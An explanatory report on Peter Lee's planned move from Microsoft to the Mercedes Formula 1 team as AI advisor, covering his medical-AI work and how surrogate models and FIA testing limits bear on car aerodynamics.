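# Peter Lee's planned move from Microsoft to the Mercedes Formula 1 team as AI advisor

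## What was reported about the move

Peter Lee, a computer scientist who led Microsoft's research laboratories and then its science organisation, Microsoft Science, plans to join the Mercedes Formula 1 team as an advisor on artificial intelligence. He told the business magazine Fortune of the plan on 12 October 2026, about two weeks after announcing his departure from Microsoft. Nearly everything public about the job comes from that interview, *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team* (Herrera, 2026).

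The role is a new one at the team. Its exact title was still under discussion in October, and the expected contract would run for one year, with an option for a second. Lee named four tasks:

1. He would use AI on physics problems of the team's car.
2. He would break down the barriers that separate departments and their data.
3. He would build financial models and predictive models.
4. He would advise the team on how the sport's regulators might govern the use of AI.

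Herrera described each task in no more than a phrase. The article leaves out when Lee would start, whom he would report to, whether he would have any staff, and how much of his time the work would take.

Lee gave Herrera a personal reason for the move, saying "I have always wanted to be a racer" and that he grew up racing karts, the small open vehicles in which most professional drivers begin. He also said he was "in disbelief that they would think of me", which suggests the team approached him, though only Lee's account is public.

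### Formula 1, the FIA and Mercedes

Formula 1 is the top class of racing for single-seat cars with uncovered wheels. Each team designs and builds its own car and enters two in every race, which is why teams are also called "constructors". In 2026, eleven teams competed in 23 races (Grands Prix) between March and December. All the teams use the same make of tyre, and some buy their engines from a rival. McLaren, Williams and Alpine raced with Mercedes engines in 2026.

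The Mercedes team has over 2,000 staff at two English sites, Brackley and Brixworth, according to a joint statement by Microsoft and the team in January (Microsoft, 2026). The team is a separate company from the carmaker Mercedes-Benz, which owns a third of it. The chemicals group INEOS owns another third, and a holding company controlled by Toto Wolff, the team's chief executive and team principal, owns the rest, according to Mercedes F1's *George Kurtz Appointed Technology Advisor and Joins the Team’s Long-Term Ownership Group* (2025).

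The first ten finishers in a Grand Prix score 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points. Six of the 2026 race weekends also had a sprint, a shorter race worth fewer points. The driver with the most points at the end of the season wins the drivers' championship, and the constructors' championship adds together the points of a team's two cars.

The last race of 2026, in Abu Dhabi on 6 December, shows how a team's points are added up. Red Bull and McLaren arrived level on points for third place among the constructors. Red Bull's cars finished first and eighth, scoring 25 + 4 = 29 points. McLaren's finished second and fourth, scoring 18 + 12 = 30, which put McLaren third by one point. Officials then reviewed a late fight between McLaren's Lando Norris and George Russell of Mercedes. They gave Norris a five-second penalty for leaving the track and gaining a lasting advantage, as Beyond the Flag's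 *Formula 1 changes the standings, immediately after the 2026 season ends* (2026) reports. The penalty turned his 0.743-second lead over Russell into a 4.257-second deficit and dropped him to fifth. McLaren's score for the day fell to 28 and Red Bull took third place, as Formula 1's official website confirmed in *What the teams said* (2026).

The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), the governing body of international motorsport, writes and enforces the rules of Formula 1, including those behind such a penalty. The rules cover driving conduct and car design. They also limit how much a team may spend in a year and how much it may test its car's aerodynamics in wind tunnels and computer simulations. Herrera did not name the "regulators" in Lee's fourth task, but in Formula 1 the word almost certainly refers to the FIA.

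Mercedes won both championships in 2026. The team adapted better than its rivals to that season's new technical rules, which brought engines that rely more on electric power and wings that adjust while the car is moving. Its driver Kimi Antonelli won the drivers' title in Mexico City on 1 November, with four races left. Powling (2026), in *Wolff email to Mercedes staff after Kimi Antonelli title win revealed*, reported that Antonelli, at 20, became the youngest champion in the sport's history. Mercedes won the constructors' title a week later in São Paulo, where it was 142 points ahead of Ferrari, according to Wong (2026), in *F1 Team Principals congraulate Mercedes on 2026 Constructors' Championship win*. It was the team's ninth constructors' title, after eight in a row from 2014 to 2021.

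F1VILÁG's *Íme a 2026-os Forma-1-es világbajnokság végeredménye!* (2026), published after the Norris penalty, lists Antonelli with 442 points in the final drivers' table, Max Verstappen of Red Bull with 341 and Russell with 294. The two Mercedes drivers brought their team 736 points. Some reports give 734, including El Destape's *Así quedó la Copa de Constructores de la Fórmula 1* (2026), whose table dates from the evening of the race, before the penalty moved Russell from fifth to fourth and gave him two more points. Ferrari came second among the teams with 545. Mercedes won 13 races and finished second or third another 14 times, according to the team's own count, reported in Ashby's *Mercedes ends 2026 F1 season with both titles after Abu Dhabi podium* (2026).

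So Lee would be joining the reigning champions. He could not have known that for certain when he spoke to Fortune the day after the Singapore Grand Prix, because six races remained and neither title was settled. The team's success also makes it hard to judge from results any effect he later has, since a team that has just won both titles has little room to improve.

### The sequence of events

- **22 January 2026.** Microsoft and the Mercedes team announced a partnership of several years, under which the team uses Microsoft's cloud computing and AI tools. Each put out the news on its own website, the team's version being Mercedes F1's *Mercedes-AMG PETRONAS F1 Team and Microsoft Unite to Drive Innovation* (2026).
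- **Earlier in 2026 than October.** Lee handed over the leadership of Microsoft Research and became president of Microsoft Science. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, quoted his explanation on LinkedIn that the new post would "reduce my management responsibilities" and leave more time for technical work.
- **1 October.** Lee was leaving the company altogether, Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reported for GeekWire. He had shared the news that week.
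- **12 October.** Fortune published the interview. The Mercedes team did not immediately respond to the magazine's request for comment.
- **13 October.** Other outlets took up the story, among them GeekWire and news sites in Sweden and the Netherlands.
- **20 November.** Wolff and Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, gave Yahoo Finance a joint interview about AI at the team. Lee's name does not come up in the account by Scott (2026), in *Toto Wolff Backs Human Instinct Over Data*.

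No start date, final title or Mercedes statement about Lee had emerged by 7 December 2026, the day after the season ended. No new reports of the appointment had emerged since 13 October.

### Who has confirmed what

| Point | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Lee is leaving Microsoft | Lee, in the announcement that Stiffler reported |
| Mercedes has a new AI advisor role for him, with four tasks | Lee, speaking to Herrera |
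| The contract is for one year with an option for a second, and the title is still open | Herrera, who does not say where the terms come from |
| Lee's duties as president of Microsoft Science | Microsoft |
| Microsoft and the Mercedes team are partners | Both companies, in a joint statement |
| Mercedes has signed Lee | Nobody, on the record |

Lee's account is good evidence for the planned move because he spoke under his own name about his own next job, and a person in his position would have little to gain from inventing one. The contract terms probably come from him too, since he is the only person Herrera quotes. But Lee is one of two parties to the agreement, and its details were unsettled when he described it, so the evidence supports saying only that he plans to join.

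The lack of a press release from Mercedes is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. The team did announce a similar advisor in November 2025, when it named George Kurtz, the chief executive of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, as its Technology Advisor. It published his title, an outline of his duties and a welcome from Wolff at the same time. On that precedent, Mercedes would normally announce Lee's role once the contract is signed. But Kurtz was also buying 15% of Wolff's holding company, or about 5% of the team, and a change of ownership calls for a public statement in a way that a one-year advisory contract does not. Scott's article is even weaker evidence of a problem, because it is a short second-hand account of an interview on a broader subject.

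According to the Kurtz announcement, he is to support the team's "innovation and technology strategy", with a focus that includes data analytics and performance. Some of that sounds close to what Lee described, and how the two advisors would divide the work is not public.

No Microsoft statement on Lee's departure or his next employer has surfaced. Microsoft's profile of Lee sets out his duties and earlier career, and the January statement describes the partnership with the team. The partnership may have led to the job, but that is a guess, because Herrera's article does not mention the partnership and neither company has linked it to Lee. One reason to suspect a connection is that CrowdStrike had been a partner of the team since 2019 when its chief executive became an advisor.

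The reports of 13 October add little evidence for the move, because their details match Fortune's and none of them comes from Mercedes. *AI ska jaga sekunder i Formel 1* (Jacobs, 2026) credits Fortune for the news, the tasks and the length of the contract. GeekWire's follow-up, *Microsoft’s top science exec is leaving to fulfill a childhood dream* (Bishop, 2026), keeps the cautious "plans to join" in its summary and describes the role much as Fortune did. In the Netherlands, *Mercedes strikt Microsoft-kopstuk Peter Lee voor cruciale AI-rol* (Bastin, 2026) appeared within six hours of Fortune's report and presented the hire as fact, with a headline saying that Mercedes had landed Lee.

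Pre-season testing for 2027 is due to start on 24 February, according to El Destape, and the first race is on 14 March. A one-year contract that began over the winter would cover roughly one full season, including the car's development during it. If Lee started in the middle of the year, the contract would span parts of two seasons and involve two cars.

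## Peter Lee's work on AI in science and medicine

Lee trained as a specialist in programming languages, held a university post for 23 years and then spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he devoted more and more of his time to medicine. He would come to Mercedes from outside motor racing, and his Microsoft profile lists no work on vehicles or aerodynamics.

### From compilers to Microsoft Science

Lee received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1987, according to Akarinohon's *Peter Lee (computer scientist)*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry. His thesis was about compilers, the programs that translate the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Writing a compiler by hand is slow, and Lee studied how to generate one automatically from a precise description of what a programming language means. He joined Carnegie Mellon University in 1987 and later headed its computer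 science department. When Microsoft (2010) hired him, it singled out his research on software security and reliability.

Just before that move, he worked at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. There he founded the Transformational Convergence Technology Office, as Repertoire (2025) reported. The office built working capabilities in machine learning, data science and computational social science, which uses large data sets to study groups of people.

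Microsoft hired Lee to run its research laboratory in Redmond, and by 2013 he headed all of Microsoft Research. He later ran MSR NExT, a part of Microsoft Research meant to create "potentially disruptive technologies", according to Edge's *Peter Lee*. The projects he managed included new processor designs for Microsoft's cloud, experimental undersea data centres, and neural networks for live translation in Skype, according to The Org's *Peter Lee*. After running Microsoft Healthcare, he took over Microsoft Research again in 2020, GeekWire reported. By May 2025 he oversaw 13 laboratories around the world.

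No founding announcement for Microsoft Science has been found, but other dates indicate roughly when it began. Lee still headed Microsoft Research on 3 December 2025, when Albergotti interviewed him for *Microsoft research chief on the importance of self-disruption* (2025) about the difficulties facing researchers inside companies. According to Stackforce, a website of career profiles, he became president of Microsoft Science in February 2026 and gave up Microsoft Research in March. He had the new title by 10 March, the date of the Lifers with Christina Farr podcast episode *President of Microsoft Science saw ChatGPT coming* (2026). He therefore led the organisation for about eight months before announcing his departure.

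Microsoft tasked the organisation with speeding up discovery in the physical, biological and medical sciences using AI and other new technologies. Lee took the post to do less management, which suggests the organisation is small. Microsoft's description of the organisation does not list its teams, staff numbers or budget.

Microsoft Science does not seem to have taken over all of the company's scientific research. Igor Tsyganskiy succeeded Lee at Microsoft Research, and AI Engineer's *Microsoft Research* describes the laboratories under Tsyganskiy as still working on scientific discovery and human health. In mid-2026, *Issue 05* of Signal Magazine, a Microsoft publication, introduced Lee as president of Microsoft Science but placed a cancer project, Project Ex Vivo, at Microsoft Research. Lee's best-known work in medicine predates Microsoft Science and comes from his years at Microsoft Healthcare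 and Microsoft Research.

### InnerEye: outlining organs for radiotherapy

InnerEye was a Microsoft project to automate a step in planning radiotherapy, the outlining of tumours and organs on scans. Radiotherapy kills a tumour with beams of radiation, which also damage the healthy tissue they cross. A specialist therefore goes through a CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray image) slice by slice and outlines the tumour and each nearby organ that the radiation should spare. Planning software uses these outlines to work out how to aim the beams. The outlining can take more than an hour per patient, and two specialists will draw slightly different outlines.

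A CT scan is a grid of small cubes, called voxels, each with a number for how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. Researchers train a neural network on scans that experts have already outlined. The network gives every voxel a label, such as "bladder", "left thigh bone" or "background", and the researchers adjust it whenever its labels differ from the experts'. The trained network can then label new scans, and the edge of each labelled region becomes an outline for a clinician to check and correct.

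Oktay, Nanavati and colleagues tested the method in *Evaluation of Deep Learning to Augment Image Guided Radiotherapy*, published in JAMA Network Open in November 2020. They used 519 pelvic scans from men with prostate cancer and 242 head and neck scans, collected from eight clinical sites. The models had to outline 15 organs.

The researchers measured accuracy partly with the Dice score, which compares the region a model marks (A) with the region an expert marks (B):

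Dice = 2 × (voxels in both A and B) ÷ (voxels in A + voxels in B)

If each region has 1,000 voxels and they share 980, the score is 2 × 980 ÷ 2,000, or 98%. For the left thigh bone, the models averaged 98.52% on scans from the same source as their training data and 98.04% on scans from elsewhere. The drop is small, which matters because such a model can do well on images from one hospital's scanner and badly on another's. The thigh bone is an easy case, though, because bone stands out sharply on a CT scan. Soft organs are harder, and even experts disagree about where their edges lie.

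Oktay and colleagues therefore also measured how much experts differed from one another and used that as the standard. For 13 of the 15 organs, the models' outlines were within the range of disagreement between experts.

The most striking result was the time saved. Correcting the models' outlines took an average of 4.98 minutes for a head and neck scan and 3.40 minutes for a prostate scan. Drawing everything by hand on the same head and neck scans took a radiation oncologist 73.25 minutes and another expert reader 86.75 minutes, so the models saved 93% of the oncologist's time. (The manual times come from the journal's correction, *Error in Abstract* (2020), published nine days after the paper.) The researchers timed the corrections on only ten scans of each kind, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

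Herrera described InnerEye as a project to outline both tumours and healthy tissue. The published results are for organs at risk, which radiation should spare, so they are not evidence that the models could outline a tumour. Oktay and colleagues also did not measure whether a patient would receive a different radiation dose if planners relied on the automatic outlines.

A later study of 25 patients with head and neck cancer, *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy*, did look at the dose. The researchers used a commercial program to outline the organs, then recalculated each treatment plan from those outlines. Four oncologists rated the 259 outlines, and the average for every organ was above 4, the score for "acceptable with corrections". The average dose to the treated area changed by less than 1 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation; a full course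 for this kind of cancer is usually around 70 gray. The differences for healthy organs were mostly negligible, and the researchers judged the one outlier, at the spinal cord, non-critical. So by then the general method worked well enough to use under a doctor's supervision, though the study was small and limited to a single centre.

### Trying out GPT-4 before its release

Lee's own role is clearer in the early tests of GPT-4 in medicine. He was in a group at Microsoft that had access to the language model for several months before OpenAI released it in March 2023. About two weeks after the release, Lee and two colleagues, Sébastien Bubeck and Joseph Petro, described what they had tried in *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, an article for the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

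They had GPT-4 turn a transcript of a doctor's conversation with a patient into a medical note, answer questions from the US medical licensing exam, and give the kind of advice a doctor might ask a colleague for on a difficult case. It got more than 90% of the exam questions right, which was a surprise at the time because nobody had trained it specifically for medicine.

A busy reader could easily miss the errors. In one note, GPT-4 included a plausible-looking figure for the patient's body mass index, a measure based on height and weight, although the transcript held no information from which to calculate it. When Lee and his colleagues opened a new session and asked GPT-4 to check the note against the transcript, it found the mistake. They suggested this kind of check as one safeguard, though a model can also miss errors when checking.

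The article consisted of worked examples and an argument about risks, so it could not show how often such errors occur. Other Microsoft researchers, including Harsha Nori and Eric Horvitz, tested GPT-4 systematically on medical questions and published the results in a 2023 paper.

Lee also wrote a book about GPT-4, *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (April 2023), with the journalist Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane, a physician and researcher at Harvard. Two years later he revisited its claims in a podcast series, interviewing clinicians, patients and hospital administrators. In the introduction, which appears in Microsoft Research's *Reimagining healthcare delivery and public health with AI* (2025), he said that because GPT-4 was still a secret when they wrote the book, "we had to speculate". He then asked what they had got right and wrong.

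Lee deserves credit for raising the question in public, but interviewing guests he chose himself is a weak test of the book. One guest in August 2025 was Gianrico Farrugia, chief executive of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Its board of trustees had elected Lee as a member three months earlier.

By 2026 Lee was talking less about what a chatbot could tell a doctor and more about how hospitals organise their work. According to the summary of his March conversation with Christina Farr on Lifers, he discussed how AI could remove administrative layers whose job is "coordination" and how it turns specialist jobs into "full stack" ones, a software term for a person who handles every part of a system. This was mostly a change of emphasis, since the 2023 book already had a chapter called "The Ultimate Paperwork Shredder". The focus on organisation is also close to the second of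 his tasks at Mercedes, breaking down the barriers between departments.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system of 2025

Herrera's article also mentions an AI tool that Microsoft presented in 2025 as four times more accurate at diagnosis than a group of doctors. Nori, Daswani and colleagues built the tool at Microsoft AI, a division separate from the laboratories Lee ran, and reported the figure in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The paper's 15 authors include the division's head, Mustafa Suleyman, but not Lee, and the acknowledgements do not name him.

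Earlier tests of medical AI usually gave a model the whole case at once and asked for the answer. A real doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and has to know when to stop. To imitate this, Nori and colleagues took 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025 and turned each into an exchange of several steps:

1. The doctor or AI system receives two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and has not improved on antibiotics.
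2. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.
3. A language model that holds the full case file, the "Gatekeeper", answers only what the doctor or system has asked.
4. A second language model, the "Judge", compares the final diagnosis with the published one and marks it from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would then be largely the same.

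Doctors and AI systems often ordered tests that the original patient never had. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this hinted that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. The researchers changed the Gatekeeper so that it invented a result consistent with the rest of the case. Doctors then reviewed 508 of its answers and flagged eight as possible problems, but found none that revealed the diagnosis.

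The researchers also counted the cost of each case, charging $300 for every visit to a doctor and taking test prices from a large US health system's 2023 list. Otherwise, a system could score well by ordering every available test.

The MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five members of a medical panel. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and the second picks the tests that would best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

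In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's model o3 pursued a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model checked early on whether the patient had swallowed something in the hospital. The patient admitted it and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

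For comparison, 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through cases in the same text interface. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They had no limit on time or tests, but could not use search engines, language models or other medical references. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
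|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with the panel, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

"Four times more accurate" is the ratio of about 80% to 20%. Most of that gap comes from the language model, since o3 alone scored 78.6%. The panel's main effect was to cut o3's costs by about 70%. The version that reached 79.9% cost only 19% less than the doctors, and the most accurate version cost 2.4 times as much as they did, although Herrera wrote that the tool worked "at a fraction of the cost."

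The doctors were also at a disadvantage. The journal picks these cases because they are hard and instructive, and a primary care doctor would normally refer many of them to a specialist, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. The ban on reference works was reasonable because the original articles are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But it took away tools that doctors use every day, while o3 had been trained on a great deal of medical text. The best doctor got 41% of the cases right, and it is unknown how much better the doctors would have done with a search engine and a colleague to ask.

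A second weakness is that none of the patients was healthy, so the researchers could not measure false alarms. A system that flags a possible rare disease in everybody could do well on these cases but cause a lot of harm in an ordinary clinic.

The researchers held back the 56 most recent cases until their methods were final, and most of those appeared after the models' training data ended. The panel with no budget limit got 83.9% of these cases right, slightly more than on the full set, which makes it less likely that the models had simply memorised the published answers. The doctors worked only on cases from this group. The results are therefore good evidence that the system beats a generalist working alone on hard written cases, but no evidence that it beats a hospital, where generalists and specialists work together.

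### What Lee did himself and what he managed

| Work | Lee's part |
|---|---|
| Compiler and software reliability research | His own research as an academic |
| The DARPA technology office | He founded and directed it |
| Medical trials of GPT-4, the article and the book | He did the work with co-authors |
| InnerEye | He headed Microsoft Research when its evaluation appeared, but is not one of the 15 authors |
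| Microsoft Research's AI models for weather and materials | He headed the laboratories |
| The diagnostic system of 2025 | No documented part |

Lee's role in InnerEye is uncertain. Herrera presents it as one of the projects Lee worked on, and Lee may well have provided money and staff or helped set its direction. Oktay and colleagues did the technical work.

The research Lee managed includes his work closest to the physics of a racing car. Aurora, a Microsoft Research model, predicts weather from patterns in past data, whereas a conventional forecast solves the equations of moving air step by step. Engineers solve similar equations, on a far smaller scale, to study the airflow around a car. Lee's laboratories also produced MatterGen and MatterSim, two tools for designing new materials, which Microsoft Research presented in January 2025. Someone who runs the organisation behind such models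 learns how much data and computing power the models need and which specialists can build them. That experience does not make someone an aerodynamicist, but Mercedes already employs aerodynamicists.

Lee's technical training is in software, which should help him judge whether an engineering program works as intended. That matters to a team that designs much of its car on computers. He needed a related skill in the GPT-4 trials, where he had to try an unfamiliar model on real tasks and look for answers that were plausible but wrong. Engineers need to be just as skeptical of a model that predicts how a new wing will perform. But they need a physical test to check that prediction, whereas Lee could check a medical note against a transcript.

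Several of Lee's jobs involved putting research into practical use, which usually means getting separate departments to cooperate. He also served on President Obama's Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity and has testified before House and Senate committees. This government experience is useful preparation for advising on how regulators might treat AI, although Lee has no known history with the FIA.

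His knowledge of medicine will be of little direct use to the team, but he has some practical experience with cars beyond the karts of his youth. Bishop's article links to a 2025 GeekWire profile whose headline describes Lee as a "car geek" who converts classic cars to electric power. His background matches the job least in financial modelling, which his Microsoft profile does not mention.

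## Using AI on the physics of the car

Lee has not said which physics problems he would work on at Mercedes. Judging by how the sport works, the focus would probably be aerodynamics, the way air flows around the car, though what he told Fortune would fit the engine, the cooling or the tyres just as well. Teams may simulate the airflow around thousands of new shapes a year, which gives them the kind of data that machine-learning models need. The FIA also caps the number of those simulations, so a prediction that replaces one is valuable.

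### How a team develops the shape of a car

The wings and floor of a Formula 1 car push it down onto the track. This downforce increases the tyres' grip without adding mass for them to turn, so the car can take a corner faster before it slides. The same surfaces cause drag, the air resistance that slows the car on the straights, so designers look for shapes with a lot of downforce and little drag.

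Downforce = ½ × air density × speed² × reference area × downforce coefficient

The coefficient depends on the car's shape. Because the formula squares the speed, a car has four times as much downforce at 300 km/h as at 150 km/h. Older cars produced downforce equal to their weight at roughly 150 km/h, according to *F1 Aerodynamics*, a guide from Neural Concept, which sells AI software to engineers. The 2026 rules cut downforce by about 30% and the minimum weight from 800 to 768 kilograms. A 2026 car therefore has to go about 17% faster than its predecessor before its downforce equals its weight (√(0.96 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 1.17).

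Engineers improve the shape in a loop:

1. An aerodynamicist draws a new version of a part, such as the edge of the floor.
2. A CFD program simulates the airflow around the car with that part fitted.
3. If the result looks promising, the team makes the part for a scale model and tests it in a wind tunnel.
4. The team builds the part at full size and runs it on the track, often in Friday practice.
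5. Engineers compare the three sets of results, work out why they differ, and draw the next version.

The simulation in step 2 rests on the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For air of constant density, the main one is:

∂u/∂t + u·∇u = −(1/ρ)∇P + ν∇²u

Here u is the air's velocity, P its pressure, ρ its density and ν its viscosity. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of air. The right side is the push it gets from differences in pressure, plus the friction with neighbouring air moving at a different speed. Nobody has a general formula for the solution, so a CFD program divides the space around the car into millions of small cells. It then calculates how much air and momentum cross from each cell into the next, and repeats this until the flow settles. To get the total force, it multiplies the pressure on each small patch of the car's surface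 by the patch's area, sums the results, and adds a smaller contribution from friction.

Smaller cells show more detail but need much more computing. Halving their width in every direction gives eight times as many cells. In many methods the time step has to halve as well, because the air must not cross more than one cell per step, and the simulation then takes 16 times as much computing. The smallest eddies are still far too small to resolve on a whole car, so engineers use approximate models of turbulence, which are least reliable where the air breaks away from a surface. According to Neural Concept, a detailed simulation of a full car takes hours or days on a large group of computers. Mercedes runs its CFD on AMD-based servers from the computer maker HPE, according to HPE's *Getting to the starting line* (2026).

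A wind tunnel uses real air, so it needs no model of turbulence. A belt runs under the wheels at the speed of the air, and instruments measure the forces on a scale model of the car as it moves up, down and sideways. But the FIA's *Section F* (2026), the part of the sport's rules that covers work at the factory, limits the scale model to 60% of full size and the air to 50 metres per second (180 km/h). The flow pattern depends on speed multiplied by length, so a 60% model at the top permitted speed behaves like a full-size car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), which is slow for a corner where downforce matters.

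Track testing uses a full-size car at real speed, but engineers have much less control over the conditions. Tyres squash, the wind gusts and no two laps are the same. Engineers fit pressure probes to the car in practice, sometimes in large frames behind the wheels. Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI to help design future F1 cars after AWS becomes FIA partner* that a car carries around 300 sensors. The team sends the readings back to Brackley for analysis. When results from the simulation, wind tunnel and track differ, the engineers have to find the cause before they can trust the next simulation.

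### How a surrogate model works

A surrogate model predicts the result of a simulation without running it. An engineer with a good one could sort through hundreds of floor-edge designs in an afternoon and simulate only the most promising.

The engineers start with an archive of past simulations. Each example pairs a shape and a driving condition with the pressures the CFD program calculated. One shape can supply many examples, because the team can simulate it at several ride heights, steering angles and wing settings.

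They then have to describe the shape in numbers. The simplest way is a short list of measurements, such as the length and angle of each wing flap. A model can learn from such lists with few examples, but it cannot handle a shape that the measurements don't describe, such as a flap with a new kink in it. They can instead give the model the surface itself, as many thousands of points or small triangles. This works for almost any shape, but the model needs more training data.

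The model learns the pressure at each point from the simulations, as InnerEye learned its labels from experts' outlines. Adding up the predicted pressures gives the downforce and drag. Predicting the two forces directly is easier, but with the pressures an engineer can tell which part of the car a gain comes from and spot a prediction that makes no physical sense.

Before anyone relies on the model, the engineers test it on simulations they kept out of the training data. They have to choose these simulations carefully because an archive contains long series of nearly identical cars. A model trained on versions 41 and 43 of a wing will do well on version 42 even if it has learned little about how air flows around a car.

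Unfamiliar shapes are the main weakness. InnerEye worked well on scans from new sources, but thigh bones are all much the same shape, while a racing team looks for shapes that nobody has tried. A small change to the front wing can also move a vortex, a narrow spiral of spinning air, so that it strikes a different part of the floor several metres behind. If no car in the archive behaved like that, the model has little basis for predicting it. The 2026 rules made this problem worse by replacing the tunnels under the 2022–2025 cars with a partly flat floor and a larger diffuser, the rising section of floor at the rear, so much of what a model learned from the older floors will not apply to the new ones.

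Even on familiar shapes, a surrogate's average error can mislead, because it doesn't measure how often the surrogate puts two similar designs in the right order, which is what a team needs to know. In an invented example, a car makes 10,000 newtons of downforce at some speed, a new floor edge would add 30, and the surrogate's typical error is 100 newtons, or 1%. If its errors were bell-shaped and unrelated between the old and new floors, the typical error in the difference would be 141 newtons, and the surrogate would pick the better floor only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In practice the errors on two similar cars are related, because the model makes the same mistakes about everything the cars have in common. If the correlation between the errors were 0.95, the typical error in the difference would fall to about 32 newtons, and the surrogate would pick the better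 floor about 83% of the time.

The surrogate is most useful for deciding what to simulate next. Engineers can train several versions of it and treat their disagreement about a design as a measure of uncertainty. They can then give each design a score:

Score = predicted gain + k × uncertainty

The engineers choose k based on how much risk they are willing to take. Suppose design A has a predicted gain of 40 newtons with an uncertainty of 5, and design B has one of 30 with an uncertainty of 25. With k = 0, they would simulate A. With k = 1, A scores 45 and B scores 55, so they would simulate B. B may turn out much better than A, and even if it doesn't, its result will improve the model more. The engineers then add the result to the training data and score the remaining designs again.

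A surrogate trained on CFD simulations also learns their errors, including those where air breaks away from the car's surface. If engineers search thousands of designs for the highest predicted downforce, they will tend to find ones for which the prediction is too high. They still need wind tunnel and track tests to catch these.

### What the public evidence shows

Teams keep their aerodynamic data confidential, so outsiders cannot check how accurate their surrogate models are. The public evidence comes from companies that sell the technology and from other parts of motorsport.

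In one trial with IBM, the Italian racing car maker Dallara designed several versions of the rear diffuser for a car similar to a Le Mans Prototype 2, a class of endurance racer. Engineers evaluated them with ordinary CFD and with a surrogate that IBM had trained on Dallara's simulations. Comparing the two methods on the same designs is the right kind of test, but this one was fairly easy because the designs differed in a single part and the training data came from the company that drew them. A Formula 1 team changes the wings, floor and bodywork together over a season. Because the data belong to Dallara, other researchers cannot repeat the comparison or try harder shapes on the same model.

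When the FIA studies future rules, it trains models on its own past simulations. The models help its engineers choose which ideas deserve a full simulation, according to the Amazon Web Services executive whom Mitchell interviewed. Amazon supplies the computing, so he has a reason to praise the results, but his claim is modest. Neural Concept goes further, writing that engineering teams can now evaluate thousands of aerodynamic configurations throughout the design of a car. That is surely possible, but the number of predictions a surrogate makes doesn't show how accurate they are.

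The case for surrogates at Mercedes is therefore mainly that the method is sound and the team has an unusual need to run fewer simulations. No one knows how much lap time they would save. Neural Concept estimates that dozens of simulations of a front wing profile gain perhaps two hundredths of a second per lap, so even a very good surrogate would probably just make small improvements come slightly faster.

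### The FIA's limits on aerodynamic testing

In 2021, the FIA introduced a sliding scale that allows the most successful teams the least testing. It updates each team's place on the scale twice a year, as The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026* explains. McLaren, the 2025 champion, had the tightest limits in the first half of 2026, and Mercedes, which came second, had the next tightest.

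The year has six testing periods of roughly eight to ten weeks. In each period, a team on 100% of the allowance may use:

- 2,000 new test geometries in CFD. A car with a new wing is a new test geometry, but the same car at another ride height is not.
- 6 million units of solver computing, which the rules call 6 MAUh.
- 320 wind tunnel runs, with 80 hours of wind and 400 hours of occupying the tunnel.

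The FIA multiplies these figures by a percentage that depends on the team's place in the constructors' championship. The champion gets 70%, and each place below adds five points, up to 115% for teams in tenth place or lower and for new entrants. The penalty to Lando Norris in Abu Dhabi settled the final order of 2026, with Red Bull third behind Mercedes and Ferrari, and McLaren fourth. That order gives these allowances per period for the first half of 2027:

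| Place in 2026 | Share | New test geometries | Solver computing (MAUh) | Wind tunnel runs | Hours of wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mercedes | 70% | 1,400 | 4.2 | 224 | 56 |
| 2. Ferrari | 75% | 1,500 | 4.5 | 240 | 60 |
| 3. Red Bull | 80% | 1,600 | 4.8 | 256 | 64 |
| 4. McLaren | 85% | 1,700 | 5.1 | 272 | 68 |
| 7th place | 100% | 2,000 | 6.0 | 320 | 80 |
| 10th or lower | 115% | 2,300 | 6.9 | 368 | 92 |

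The table assumes that the 2026 limits carry over to 2027. The June 2026 issue of the rules lists no changes for 2027, but the FIA has since approved new operational rules for that year. *FIA imposes draconian rules on teams to stop cost cap exploitation* (Noble, 2026) describes rules on separating Formula 1 staff from a team's other staff and mentions no change to aerodynamic testing.

Mercedes will have the 70% allowance for the first three periods, which end on 27 June 2027. Its place in the championship on that day sets its allowance for the rest of the year. If it is still first, it may simulate 8,400 new test geometries over the whole of 2027, while a team in tenth place throughout may simulate 13,800. So the champion has the most to gain from choosing its simulations well, and it also collects training data more slowly than any of its rivals.

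A team that exceeds one of the limits, deliberately or by mistake, loses at least ten times the excess from its next allowance. In the FIA's example, a team that is allowed 320 wind tunnel runs makes 325, so it loses 50 and may make only 270 in the next period.

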